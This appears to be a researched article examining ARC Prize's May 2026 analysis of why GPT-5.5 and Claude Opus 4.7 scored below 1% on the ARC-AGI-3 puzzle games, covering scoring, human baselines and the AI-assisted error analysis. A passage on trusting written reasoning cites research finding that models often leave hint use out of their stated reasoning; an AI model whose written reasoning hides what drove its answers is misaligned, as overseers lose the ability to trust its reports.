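# ARC Prize's May 2026 analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on ARC-AGI-3

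## The games, the two models and the finding

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how the AI models GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, failed at a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, published it on 1 May 2026. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%, on a scale where 100% means using as few moves as people playing the games for the first time. To find out why the scores were so low, the foundation went through 160 recorded runs and traced the failures to three recurring errors.

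The most common failure was that a model correctly identified what a move did on the screen but did not work out how that effect mattered in the game. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and based their moves on rules that did not apply. When a model won a level, it did not carry a sound understanding of the game into the next level.

These May 2026 scores are now far out of date. In September a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% under one of the foundation's two test setups, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, under the same setup.

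### How a game runs

ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) mentioned hundreds of games, but the accompanying technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 135, all made by human designers. The foundation calls each game an environment and labels it with a four-character code such as cd82 or ls20. The designers keep the games' longer names private because a name might reveal what a game is about.

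Each game is a series of levels, at least six under the design rules, which a player must complete in order. At the start of each turn, the player receives a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. If the previous move set something in motion, several frames arrive together as a short animation. People see the grid as a picture in a browser. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that a model gets it as text, along with the number of the level it is on. The model then writes a reply, which may include a good deal of reasoning. The game executes only the last action named in the reply and returns the next frame.

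The grid does not change while the player thinks, so quick reflexes do not help. The foundation defines an action as a move the player sends to the game. Reasoning and tool calls do not count.

ARC Prize's *Actions* lists a small set of actions: five keys (ACTION1 to ACTION5), a click on a chosen cell (ACTION6), an undo (ACTION7) and a reset that restarts the level or the game. The first four keys nominally stand for up, down, left and right, but their effects vary from game to game. In cd82, for example, ACTION3 is nominally "left" but rotates a container. The fifth key has many uses, such as selecting an object or attaching one thing to another. Most games use only some of these actions, and every frame comes with a list of the available ones. The list shows that clicking is possible but not where on the grid, which has 4,096 cells.

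The player gets no rules and no description of how to win. A model's standing instructions are a few sentences stating that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with its chosen action. It has to find out everything else by acting and watching what changes.

A model also needs software, called a harness, to play the games. The harness passes frames to the model, returns its moves to the game and determines what the model can see of earlier turns. ARC Prize produced the May 2026 scores with its standard harness, a minimal setup that is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the model's visible text. The near-perfect autumn scores came from runs with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

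Three more terms recur in the analysis. A replay is the step-by-step record of one run, which anyone can watch. A reasoning trace is the text in which a model explains how it interprets the game and why it chooses a move. ARC Prize's *Execute simple action 7* describes a field of up to 16 kilobytes for attaching such text to an action. A world model is a player's working understanding of a game's rules and goal, good enough to predict what a move will do. In cd82, an adequate world model would be roughly that the container can be turned, that another key dips it in paint or pours the paint out, and that the goal is to reproduce the target picture at the top left, so the container has to face the right way before the paint is poured.

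### What the designers allowed

The games are meant to reward reasoning over prior learning. The designers therefore restricted themselves to what psychologists call core knowledge, a small stock of basic notions about the world. *ARC-AGI-3* names four kinds:

- objects, which persist, move, collide and hide one another;
- basic geometry, including symmetry, rotation, holes and the difference between inside and outside;
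- simple physics such as gravity, momentum and bouncing;
- agency, the idea that some things act with a purpose.

The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers. They also avoid cultural conventions, so a player cannot assume that green means "go".

The designers also tried to avoid making games that resembled existing video games or each other. They considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Resemblance to commercial games is harder to rule out, since almost any arrangement of blocks on a grid will remind someone of an existing game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5's reasoning on ls20, which suggested that the game might be like Breakout, with bricks at the top, a paddle, and a central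 object that could be the ball. The design rules make that a poor guess, though a model without access to those rules has no basis for rejecting it.

Difficulty should come from combining ideas the player has learned during the game. The first level is a tutorial, deliberately easy for people and machines, and later levels add new mechanics that the player must use together with the old ones. In ar25, for example, the first level is based on mirrored movement, and in the second the player can also move the mirror's axis.

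A win on an opening level is weak evidence of understanding because those levels are forgiving. The developers calculated that a player choosing moves at random wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. They generally capped random success at one in 10,000 but accepted lucky wins on tutorial levels.

Finally, people had to be able to solve the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level without having seen the game before. For many games, six or more did. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some untrained people solved each one, though many others may have failed.

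The foundation says the games test four abilities. Exploration is acting to get information, since little is available otherwise. Modelling is turning observations into a general account that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting is deciding what to aim for when no target is given, and planning and execution means finding a path to that target and adjusting it when a move has an unexpected result. The most common error in the May analysis, seeing an effect without understanding its role, is a failure of modelling. The four abilities are hard to separate in practice because a player with the wrong goal will also explore the wrong things.

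### The three sets of games

The 135 games are divided into three sets. The first is a public demo set of 25. The foundation uses a second, semi-private set of 55 to officially score commercial models. These models run on their makers' servers, so the foundation has to accept a small risk that the games will leak. The remaining 55 games are fully private and reserved for the foundation's prize competition.

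The public games are easier by design, and the private ones rely largely on mechanics that do not appear in them. In the May analysis, the scores of 0.43% and 0.18% come from the semi-private games, but the replays come from the public ones, so the replays show how the models failed at the easier games.

### The foundation and the two models

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, introduced the first ARC test in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. In it, he proposed that intelligence is better measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills than by how well it performs any particular task. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, founded ARC Prize to maintain the tests and run competitions around them. The Decoder attributes the text of the May analysis to Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president. ARC Prize itself designed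 the games, tested the models and diagnosed what had gone wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* reports that Opus 4.7 came out one week earlier. Their makers marketed both as agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.0% for Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating real computer environments.

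Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 stood out from earlier models on ARC-AGI-3. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* listed scores of 0.50% for Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Opus 4.7 therefore scored lower than Opus 4.6, although a few early levels can account for differences of this size.

### Static puzzles and interactive games

The contrast with the previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, is much larger. OpenAI lists verified scores of 85.0% for GPT-5.5 and 75.8% for Opus 4.7 on that test, which the foundation introduced in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. People take about five minutes per task on average. Untrained people can solve these tasks too. At least two non-expert testers solved each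 one, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The same model that inferred most of the hidden rules in ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap comes from how the tests are scored. ARC-AGI-2 counts solved tasks, while ARC-AGI-3 compares the model's number of moves with a human's and heavily penalises wasted ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* rightly warns that the two kinds of score are not comparable. But the penalty cannot explain the whole gap. The foundation's rules stop a run once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, and a player that finished every level at that pace would still score 4%. A score below 1% therefore means that the model left most levels unfinished.

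The rest comes from the different demands of the two formats. In a static puzzle, the designer has already gathered the evidence and chosen examples that determine the rule. The solver sees all of it at once and knows what form the answer must take. In a game, the player has to produce the evidence, and each probe uses a move. A player with the wrong idea of the goal will choose later probes based on it, and may go on for a long time collecting observations irrelevant to the real task. The player also has more to keep track of. Opus 4.7 discovered the movable axis in ar25 only at step 227, and then had to fit the discovery into a long history of earlier guesses.

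Both models did well at operating computers, so interaction alone is probably not the obstacle. In computer use, however, someone states the task, and the software is mostly of a kind that the models have seen in training. ARC-AGI-3 provides neither a stated task nor familiar software, so the low scores do not show which of the two the models had relied on more.

Another possible explanation for the high ARC-AGI-2 scores is that models had by then trained on very similar puzzles. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC code for translating numbers into colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This suggests that one Google model was familiar with the format, but not how much GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 benefited from similar training. If they benefited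 a lot, their scores of 85.0% and 75.8% overstate how well they infer rules that are new to them, and the sharp drop on ARC-AGI-3 is less surprising.

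## How a run becomes a score

ARC Prize scores a run by comparing the model's moves with people's, using a measure it calls Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). A score of 0% means the model never completed a level. Any higher score reflects both how far the model got and how efficiently it played, and the total alone does not show how much each contributed.

*ARC-AGI-3* names data, time, computing power and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and uses the number of actions as a stand-in for all of them. An action means the same thing for a person and a machine, so action counts are easier to compare than computing power. The count starts with the first move, so moves made to find out what a key does count as much as moves that carry out a finished plan.

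### Scoring one level

For each level that the model completes, the formula divides the human baseline, the number of actions a typical successful player needed, by the model's number of actions and squares the result:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)²

A model that completes a level in the baseline number of actions gets 100%. One that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level gets 0%, however close the model came to completing it.

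Without the square, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit. The designers thought this was too generous, because they wanted the score to separate nearly human play from clearly wasteful play. They took the idea of scoring success and efficiency together from robot navigation, where a measure called Success weighted by Path Length credits a robot both for reaching its goal and for taking a short route.

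A model can also beat the human baseline, and the formula limits how much it gains by doing so. If people need 20 actions for a level and a model finds a loophole that takes two, the model is ten times as efficient as the baseline. Without a limit, that one level would outweigh the rest of the game. The limit is 1.15, but the foundation's descriptions of it differ. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 132%, while the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring page give 115% as the maximum. The discrepancy affects only levels where a model beats the baseline, so it has little bearing on the May scores.

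### From levels to the total

The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 1/21 of the game's score and the last is worth 6/21. The table below shows the calculation for a made-up player who wins three of the six levels, each more slowly than the one before.

| Level | Share of the game | Actions relative to the human baseline | Level score | Contribution to the game score |
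|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | equal | 100% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 2 times | 25% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 4 times | 6.25% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 19.0% | not completed | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 23.8% | not reached | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 28.6% | not reached | 0% | 0% |

This player won half the levels but scores only about 8% for the game. The designers gave the early levels little weight because they are easier to win by luck.

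The game score also cannot exceed the combined share of the levels that the player completed, which is 28.6% in this example. Without this limit, a model that outplayed people on the early levels could use the surplus to make up for levels it never finished. The overall score is the plain average of all the game scores.

The designers compare actions level by level because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. If the formula added up all the actions in a game, a 10% change in efficiency on the sixth level would be about five actions, more than the whole first level takes. Scoring levels separately also shows where in a game a model performs poorly.

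The cutoff at five times the human number of actions is meant to save money. *ARC-AGI-3* calls its effect on scores negligible, because a level won after that point would earn less than 4% of its value. That is true for that level, but the model also loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight. Winning the second level of a six-level game at human speed adds 0.17 percentage points to an average over 55 games, almost as much as Opus 4.7's total score of 0.18%. The cutoff could therefore lower the score of a model that would have struggled on one level but played the next one well.

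### Working backwards from the published scores

The May analysis gives game scores for two public games in which Opus 4.7 won only the first level. One can use the formula to infer from these scores how efficiently it played, but ARC Prize did not report the efficiency figures itself.

In ka59, Opus won the first level in 37 actions and scored 2.04%. The game has seven levels, whose weights add up to 28, so the first level is worth 3.57% of the game. Opus earned 57% of that. Multiplying the square root of 0.57, about 0.76, by 37 gives a human baseline of about 28 actions. Opus therefore needed only about a third more actions than the baseline, even though it misunderstood what a click did.

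Opus scored only 0.15% in ar25. The first of the game's eight levels is worth 2.78%, and Opus earned about 5.4% of that because it took roughly 4.3 times the human number of actions, not far short of the cutoff. Even if it had matched the human number, Opus would have scored no more than 3.57% in ka59 and 2.78% in ar25, because it won only one level in each.

The official scores allow a similar but much rougher calculation. GPT-5.5's average of 0.43% over the 55 semi-private games adds up to about 24% of the full score for one game. If every game had six levels, GPT-5.5 would reach that total by winning the first level of five games at human speed and no other levels. Opus 4.7's 0.18% would correspond to two such wins.

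Many other combinations give the same totals. GPT-5.5 could also have won about 20 first levels with twice the human number of actions, or the first level of all 55 games with a little over three times the human number. The scores are a poor basis for ranking the two models, because ARC Prize's testing policy provides for only one run per model and the difference between 0.43% and 0.18% equals the score for winning about three first levels with the human number of actions.

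### The people behind the baseline

The foundation collected its human data in 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. They could restart a level but not return to one they had finished. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, most of which were not included in the final 135. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a lower figure of 458 participants.

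The foundation discarded sessions from a few people who had raced through the games with little effort, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus.

To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle person's count. If the number of people is even, it takes the higher of the two middle counts, such as the third-lowest of four. These players were also seeing the game for the first time, so the baseline includes the actions they took to explore and is well above the minimum needed by someone who already knew the rules.

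A level's baseline is based only on people who completed it, so it describes a typical successful player. Late levels may have very few of those. In the public game sp80, only two of the 12 recorded players reached the end. A baseline from that group would be the number of actions the slower of the two needed for the last level.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on at least two people having solved each game, so it doesn't show how a typical person would score. The foundation's table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, and its entries add up to 145 (42%) in which the person finished every level. Without lp85, which accounts for 54 of the plays but only 15 of the solves, the figure is 45%. All ten people who played r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

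Opus 4.7's two wins were the first levels of ka59 and ar25. The same table shows that three of the ten human players in ka59 won no levels and two won only the first, so half of them got no further than Opus and its result was ordinary for a human. In ar25, nine of the ten players won at least five levels, so Opus's single win was close to the worst human result.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in the comparison because its own models had just done badly, but the estimate is plausible. Fewer than half of the plays ended in a full solve, and many people who completed a level needed more actions than the baseline, so they received only part of the credit.

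### The change of April 2026

When the test came out in March, the foundation used a stricter baseline, the second-best of about ten players on each level, and capped a model's score on each level at 100%. It switched to the median player and the 1.15 limit on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

The foundation gave two reasons, both drawn from nearly a million results that people had submitted on the public games. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and the wrong one ruled out the shortest solution. With a baseline as strict as the second-best player's result, one unlucky guess could largely determine the score. Players could also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%, because they got no extra credit on the good levels to offset the bad one.

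ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and machines. That would be a large change for models scoring below 1%, but their published scores moved by less. In March, The Decoder reported 0.25% for Opus 4.6, 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.26% for GPT-5.4. The April technical paper lists 0.50%, 0.40% and 0.20%. A more lenient baseline cannot lower a score, so GPT-5.4's drop must have another cause, such as a new run.

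The foundation also replaced 15 of the public games with new versions, including ka59 and ar25, so older recordings of these games may not exactly match later ones. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both came out after the change, and their scores use the more lenient rules.

### What the runs cost

The Decoder puts the cost of GPT-5.5's run at about $10,000, or roughly $180 per game. ARC Prize calculates that its human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

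The foundation's testing policy also sets $10,000 as the limit for a single semi-private run. If a model does not finish the test, the remaining tasks count as failures, according to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A run stopped by the limit would therefore score too low. The May analysis does not mention any such interruption, and the foundation has not always kept to the limit, since its later runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000. A spending limit may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

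Running out of money could not have changed the overall result much. If GPT-5.5 had played only half of the games, doing equally well on the other half would have raised its score to 0.86%. A full run at the same level would have reached 5% only if the money had run out after about five of the 55 games.

### Does the metric exaggerate the gap?

Critics of the test have objected since its release that "humans 100%, AI below 1%" compares two different things. The human figure records whether anyone in a group of about ten solved a game. The AI figure is the average score of a single player, with deductions for every wasted move and little credit for early levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% under the AI scoring method. The critics are right about the slogan, and the foundation's own data support their objection.

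Critics also object that the formula's squaring makes a moderate difference in efficiency look large, and that its weighting does the same for a difference in progress. For example, Opus 4.7 won one of seven levels in ka59, which is 14% of the game by a simple count. The weighting reduces that to 3.57%, and the squared penalty for about nine extra actions reduces it to 2.04%, so the weighting accounts for most of the drop. The penalty matters much more in ar25, where a simple count gives 12.5%, the weighting reduces it to 2.78%, and the full formula gives 0.15%.

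The designers reply that the metric is supposed to discount brute force. A program that tries enough moves will eventually solve some levels by chance, without understanding anything, and a count of completed levels would reward that.

The foundation had seen programs of this kind succeed in a trial competition it held in the summer of 2025 with a few early games. The winner, StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network to learn which actions were likely to change the picture, and tried those. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the game states it had seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both explored as many moves as possible to try to find a winning combination.

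This is a good reason to count actions but a weaker reason to square the result, because a program that needs a hundred times as many actions as a person would score close to zero under a plain ratio too. Squaring makes the most difference to players who need two to five times as many actions as a person, and these may well include slow but thoughtful players. OpenAI also points out that the models do not know how the foundation will score them, so they have no particular reason to limit their actions.

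The foundation later found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The designers had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need many more actions than people. In one run, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so the formula evidently does not keep a capable model from a high score.

Because slower wins earn less credit, a given score represents the most levels if every win came at the slowest pace the rules allow, five times the human number of actions. On that assumption, and if every game had six levels, GPT-5.5 could have won at most about 89 of 330 levels (27%) and Opus 4.7 about 52 (16%). Their real totals were probably much lower, since one win at a better pace adds as much to the score as many slow ones.

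A comparison with people leads to the same result, though the available human data come mostly from the public games and the official scores from the semi-private ones. The foundation's April paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official test, which supports the paper's description.

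The comparison can extend beyond the public games, because every game in all three sets had to be solved by at least two of about ten people. A model that solved one game in five and took five times the human number of actions on every level would score 0.8%, nearly twice GPT-5.5's score and more than four times Opus 4.7's. Even if the metric greatly exaggerates the gap between people and machines, both models completed far less of the games than the human testers did.

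## How the 160 runs were analysed

ARC Prize analysed the 160 runs in about a week and used AI agents for much of the reading. A run can last hundreds of moves, and the model may write something before each one. ARC Prize had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with a correct solution to each game. A person then checked the findings.

### The five steps

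The foundation downloaded the logs, moves and reasoning from every GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 run on the public games. It then wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer.

In the third step, Codex and Claude Code compared the reasoning in the runs with these strategies and looked for how the models had gone wrong. This is easier than playing the game, because the agent already has the answer. But knowing the answer can also make sensible early exploration look like a mistake, since a player without instructions has to try things that turn out to be irrelevant.

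The agents came from the same two companies as the models being tested. ARC Prize does not say which models the agents used, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had just come out, so those two models may have been judging their own runs. A model with the same tendencies as the one it is judging could easily accept a bad guess as reasonable.

The fourth step was to summarise the results across games for each model, then across both models. This step identified the three recurring errors: correct observations that led to wrong rules, confusion with familiar games, and wins from which the model learned nothing. Each round of summarising moves further from the individual runs and favours patterns that are easy to state in general terms.

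Finally, a person checked the findings. ARC Prize does not report how many runs this person read or how often they disagreed with the agents. Such a check can catch false alarms, because the person can look up the move and see whether the error is there. It will not catch errors the agents overlooked unless the person also reads the runs where the agents found nothing.

The procedure also lacks a comparison with successful runs. Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 with a false theory of what a click did, so a misunderstanding found in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. It would help to know how often the same agents, given the same instructions, find such errors in successful runs, but in May 2026 there were hardly any to examine.

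### What the 160 runs consist of

ARC Prize said it was open-sourcing its analysis package, but its post does not describe the contents. The post also omits the strategies, the exact instructions for Codex and Claude Code, and a breakdown of the runs by model and game. ARC Prize wrote that it asked the agents to "find failure modes", which suggests that they came up with the error categories themselves rather than choosing from a fixed list.

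There are 25 public games and two models, so 160 runs come to about three for each pairing of game and model. The runs cannot be spread evenly over the games, because 160 is not a multiple of 25. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which control how much it thinks before answering. This is one likely reason for the repeats, and the extra runs of GPT-5.5 that the foundation made for the analysis may account for some of the others.

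Repeated runs of the same game make the sample less informative than its size suggests. A model that mistakes ls20 for Breakout in one run may well do so again in the next, so counting both adds little. The runs cover at most 25 games.

Anyone checking the analysis against the online replays may also find some text missing. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains that the harness shortens long replies and reasoning before uploading them, to fit the 16-kilobyte limit. The full text stays in recordings on the computer that ran the test. This documentation is newer than the May analysis, so the harness may have worked differently then.

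### Why GPT-5.5 needed a separate mode

GPT-5.5's normal runs returned no reasoning traces. A month after the analysis, ARC Prize's thread on its next test, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that under the original instructions, GPT and Gemini models replied with only the name of an action, such as "ACTION1". The other models wrote down their thinking, so the foundation could use Opus 4.7's ordinary runs.

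For GPT-5.5, ARC Prize used what it calls analysis mode, a separate setup meant to make the model describe how it interprets the game and decides what to try next. The explanation of GPT-5.5's failures is based on these runs, but its official score of 0.43% comes from other runs under different conditions.

The conditions matter because the standard harness keeps only a model's visible text from one action to the next. If the reply is only "ACTION1", the model will later have a record of the move but not the reason for it. OpenAI found this problem when it examined runs by its later model GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time, although it still had access to its past moves and some brief notes.

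Analysis mode probably also carried the model's text forward. If so, GPT-5.5 had notes to build on in the runs the foundation analysed, but almost none in the runs it scored. The scored model may have failed simply because it kept losing track of what it had worked out, rather than because of any of the three errors. In June the foundation changed the standard instructions to say explicitly that models could carry context forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000.

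ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 considered many ideas and committed to none. Some of this difference may come from analysis mode, which ARC Prize mentions only for GPT-5.5. Telling a model to describe its interpretation could lead it to list possibilities. The passage about Breakout that The Decoder quotes begins with "Then again", which suggests that GPT-5.5 was going through alternatives. Running Opus 4.7 in analysis mode too would have helped to separate the effect of the instructions from differences between the models.

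### Public replays and semi-private scores

The errors in the public replays can explain the semi-private scores only if the two sets of games are similar enough. ARC Prize has contradicted itself on this. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games easier, but in its later testing policy the foundation calls them harder and expects models to score lower on them.

Opus 4.8's results support the April paper, as do GPT-5.6 Sol's. In June, ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.8 had scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and attributed the gap to the public set's easier design. The statement in the testing policy may reflect the results of later, much stronger models, or it may be a mistake.

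Under the policy, the foundation also rejects an outside submission to ARC-AGI-3 if its two scores differ by more than 15 percentage points. Any two scores between 0% and 15% pass this check, so it could not have revealed a difference between the sets for models that score as low as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

If the public games are easier, the general diagnosis probably also applies to the private ones. A model that cannot work out the rules of easier games is unlikely to do so in harder ones, and the scores below 1% confirm that it did not. The mix of errors may differ, though. The private games rely largely on other mechanics, so they may remind a model of other familiar games or of none. A model will also win less often in harder games, so it will have fewer chances to draw the wrong lesson from a win.

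If the testing policy is right instead, the replays show the models playing harder games than the ones that determined their scores, so errors common in the replays might have been rarer in the official test. The low official scores would still show that the models failed, but the replays would be less reliable evidence of why.

### The most common error, without a count

ARC Prize calls the failure to turn correct observations into correct rules the "most dominant pattern", but does not say how many of the 160 runs contained this error or either of the other two. The post describes eight pairings of a model and a game in some detail, four for each model, across only five games: cd82, cn04, ls20, ka59 and ar25.

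The categories overlap, so counting the runs in each would have required rules for assigning them. For example, a model that sees an object move and concludes that it is playing Pong has drawn a wrong rule from a correct observation and has also mistaken the game for a familiar one. Codex or Claude Code could reasonably have put such a run in either category.

Runs can also fall into some categories more easily than others. Almost any player who presses a few keys will notice that something moves or turns. If the player then fails to win, the run fits the description of a correct observation without a correct rule. This error was bound to be common because it is defined so broadly and both models failed the test almost completely. Learning nothing from a win can occur only in the few runs that include a win, so a fair comparison would give the share of those runs in which it happened.

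Some failures may not fit any of the three categories. In its June thread, ARC Prize wrote that Opus 4.7 had played the public game dc22 for 295 actions, with 17 resets, without ever identifying the agent, presumably the object it was moving. That is a failure to observe something basic, whereas ARC Prize had stressed in its May post that the models' problem was not a lack of observation. One game does not refute that general description, but without a count of such failures, readers cannot tell how unusual dc22 was.

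### How far written reasoning can be trusted

The analysis treats what a model writes as a guide to why it chose a move, but earlier research gives some reason for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

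Both models are much older than the ones ARC Prize analysed, and a quiz with hints is not much like a game. But the result shows that a model can use information without writing about it, so a point's absence from the text is weak evidence that the model missed it. Part of the May analysis relies on such evidence. In cd82, Opus 4.7 wrote down what two of the keys did, but its text contained no plan that combined the two facts, and the foundation concluded that it never made one. Opus's score of 0% on the game gives that conclusion some support, since it means that Opus never carried out the right plan, if it had one.

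Wrong statements are better evidence than missing ones, particularly under the standard harness, where the model gets its own text back on later turns. Without that feedback, an explanation might be little more than a commentary on a decision the model reached in some other way. When Opus wrote in ka59 that it should click each target to fill it, that sentence became part of its input for the next move. The theory could influence later moves even if it did not fully reflect the reasoning behind the first click.

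A model that seems to have abandoned a correct theory may have lost the text in which it wrote the theory down. OpenAI reports that the harness removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The foundation and its agents could still read those messages when they analysed the run.

### How well AI models label errors

Studies of automated error labelling suggest that AI models are better at identifying the type of failure than at finding where it began. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in the recorded work of teams of AI agents into 14 types. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than expected by chance. Human experts reached 0.88 with one another. OpenAI's model o1, given definitions and examples, reached 0.77 with the human labels.

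In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set models the harder task of naming both the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which the decisive mistake occurred. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the exact step.

These figures do not transfer directly to the May analysis. Codex and Claude Code ran on newer and much more capable models, and they had a correct strategy to compare each run with. But o1 had carefully defined categories, while the coding agents apparently had to come up with their own. ARC Prize does not report how often its agents agreed with a human reader or with each other.

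The foundation's post gives many exact steps, such as step 23 in cn04 for a correct discovery and step 60 for a false sign of progress. Judging by the older results, these are the details an AI agent is most likely to get wrong, but they are also the easiest to check because anyone can open the replay at that step.

### Two accounts of the same game

ARC Prize's later comments are a rough test of how stable its interpretations are. In May, it wrote that Opus 4.7 had correctly understood the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4 and had gone on to win the first level. In June, it wrote that the model had needed 136 actions to get through that level by brute force and had never put the rule into words.

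The numbers in the two posts are compatible with a single run, though the posts may refer to different ones. A win in 136 actions and the published game score of 0.15% imply a human baseline of about 32 actions, which is plausible for an opening level. Opus's discovery at step 227, in the second level, would also fit.

If it was the same run, the foundation interpreted it in two ways within a month. Opus may have noted at step 4 that two objects moved in opposite directions without stating a general rule, and readers could disagree about whether that counts as understanding. The slow win fits the June account somewhat better, although a player can know how the pieces move without knowing where they should go.

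The June thread also described winning early levels and then pursuing a wrong goal as a new kind of failure. According to the thread, Opus 4.7 had not got far enough to fail this way. But in May the foundation had used two Opus 4.7 runs, in ka59 and ar25, to illustrate something very similar.

### Which findings hold up

The best-supported findings are those in which a model's text, moves and score are consistent with one another. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrote down a wrong theory of clicking and then failed the next level while acting on it. GPT-5.5 compared ls20 to Breakout in analysis mode, and the score shown for that game is 0%. Such cases establish that the three errors occurred, and doubts about automated labelling do not affect them much because a reader can check each case.

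The ranking of the errors has much less support, because the foundation has not published counts of the labels behind it and the categories overlap. The claim that Opus 4.7 is stubborn while GPT-5.5 is indecisive is also uncertain, since the two models wrote their text under different instructions.

The analysis explains Opus 4.7's official score more convincingly than GPT-5.5's. Opus wrote its reasoning under the same setup that produced its score, so the main assumption is that findings from the public games also apply to the semi-private ones. Explaining GPT-5.5's score also requires assuming that the model played similarly when it described its thinking and when it returned only its moves, as it did in the official runs.

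## Correct observations, wrong rules

To win, a player who has seen what the keys do still needs a rule that predicts what an action will do in a given situation, a goal, and a plan for reaching it. Two of the three errors in the May analysis arise while a model is working these out. In one, which the ARC Prize Foundation calls "true local effect, false world model", the model identifies what an action does but not its purpose in the game. In the other, "wrong level of abstraction from training data", the model takes its rules and goal from a game in its training data.

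### cd82: the missing rule

In cd82, the player copies a small target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Opus 4.7 learned the controls quickly but never completed a level. By step 4 it knew that ACTION3 rotates the container, and by step 6 it had seen ACTION5 dip the container or pour the paint.

The direction the container faces determines which side takes the new colour. According to the foundation, Opus never concluded that it had to turn the container before dipping it.

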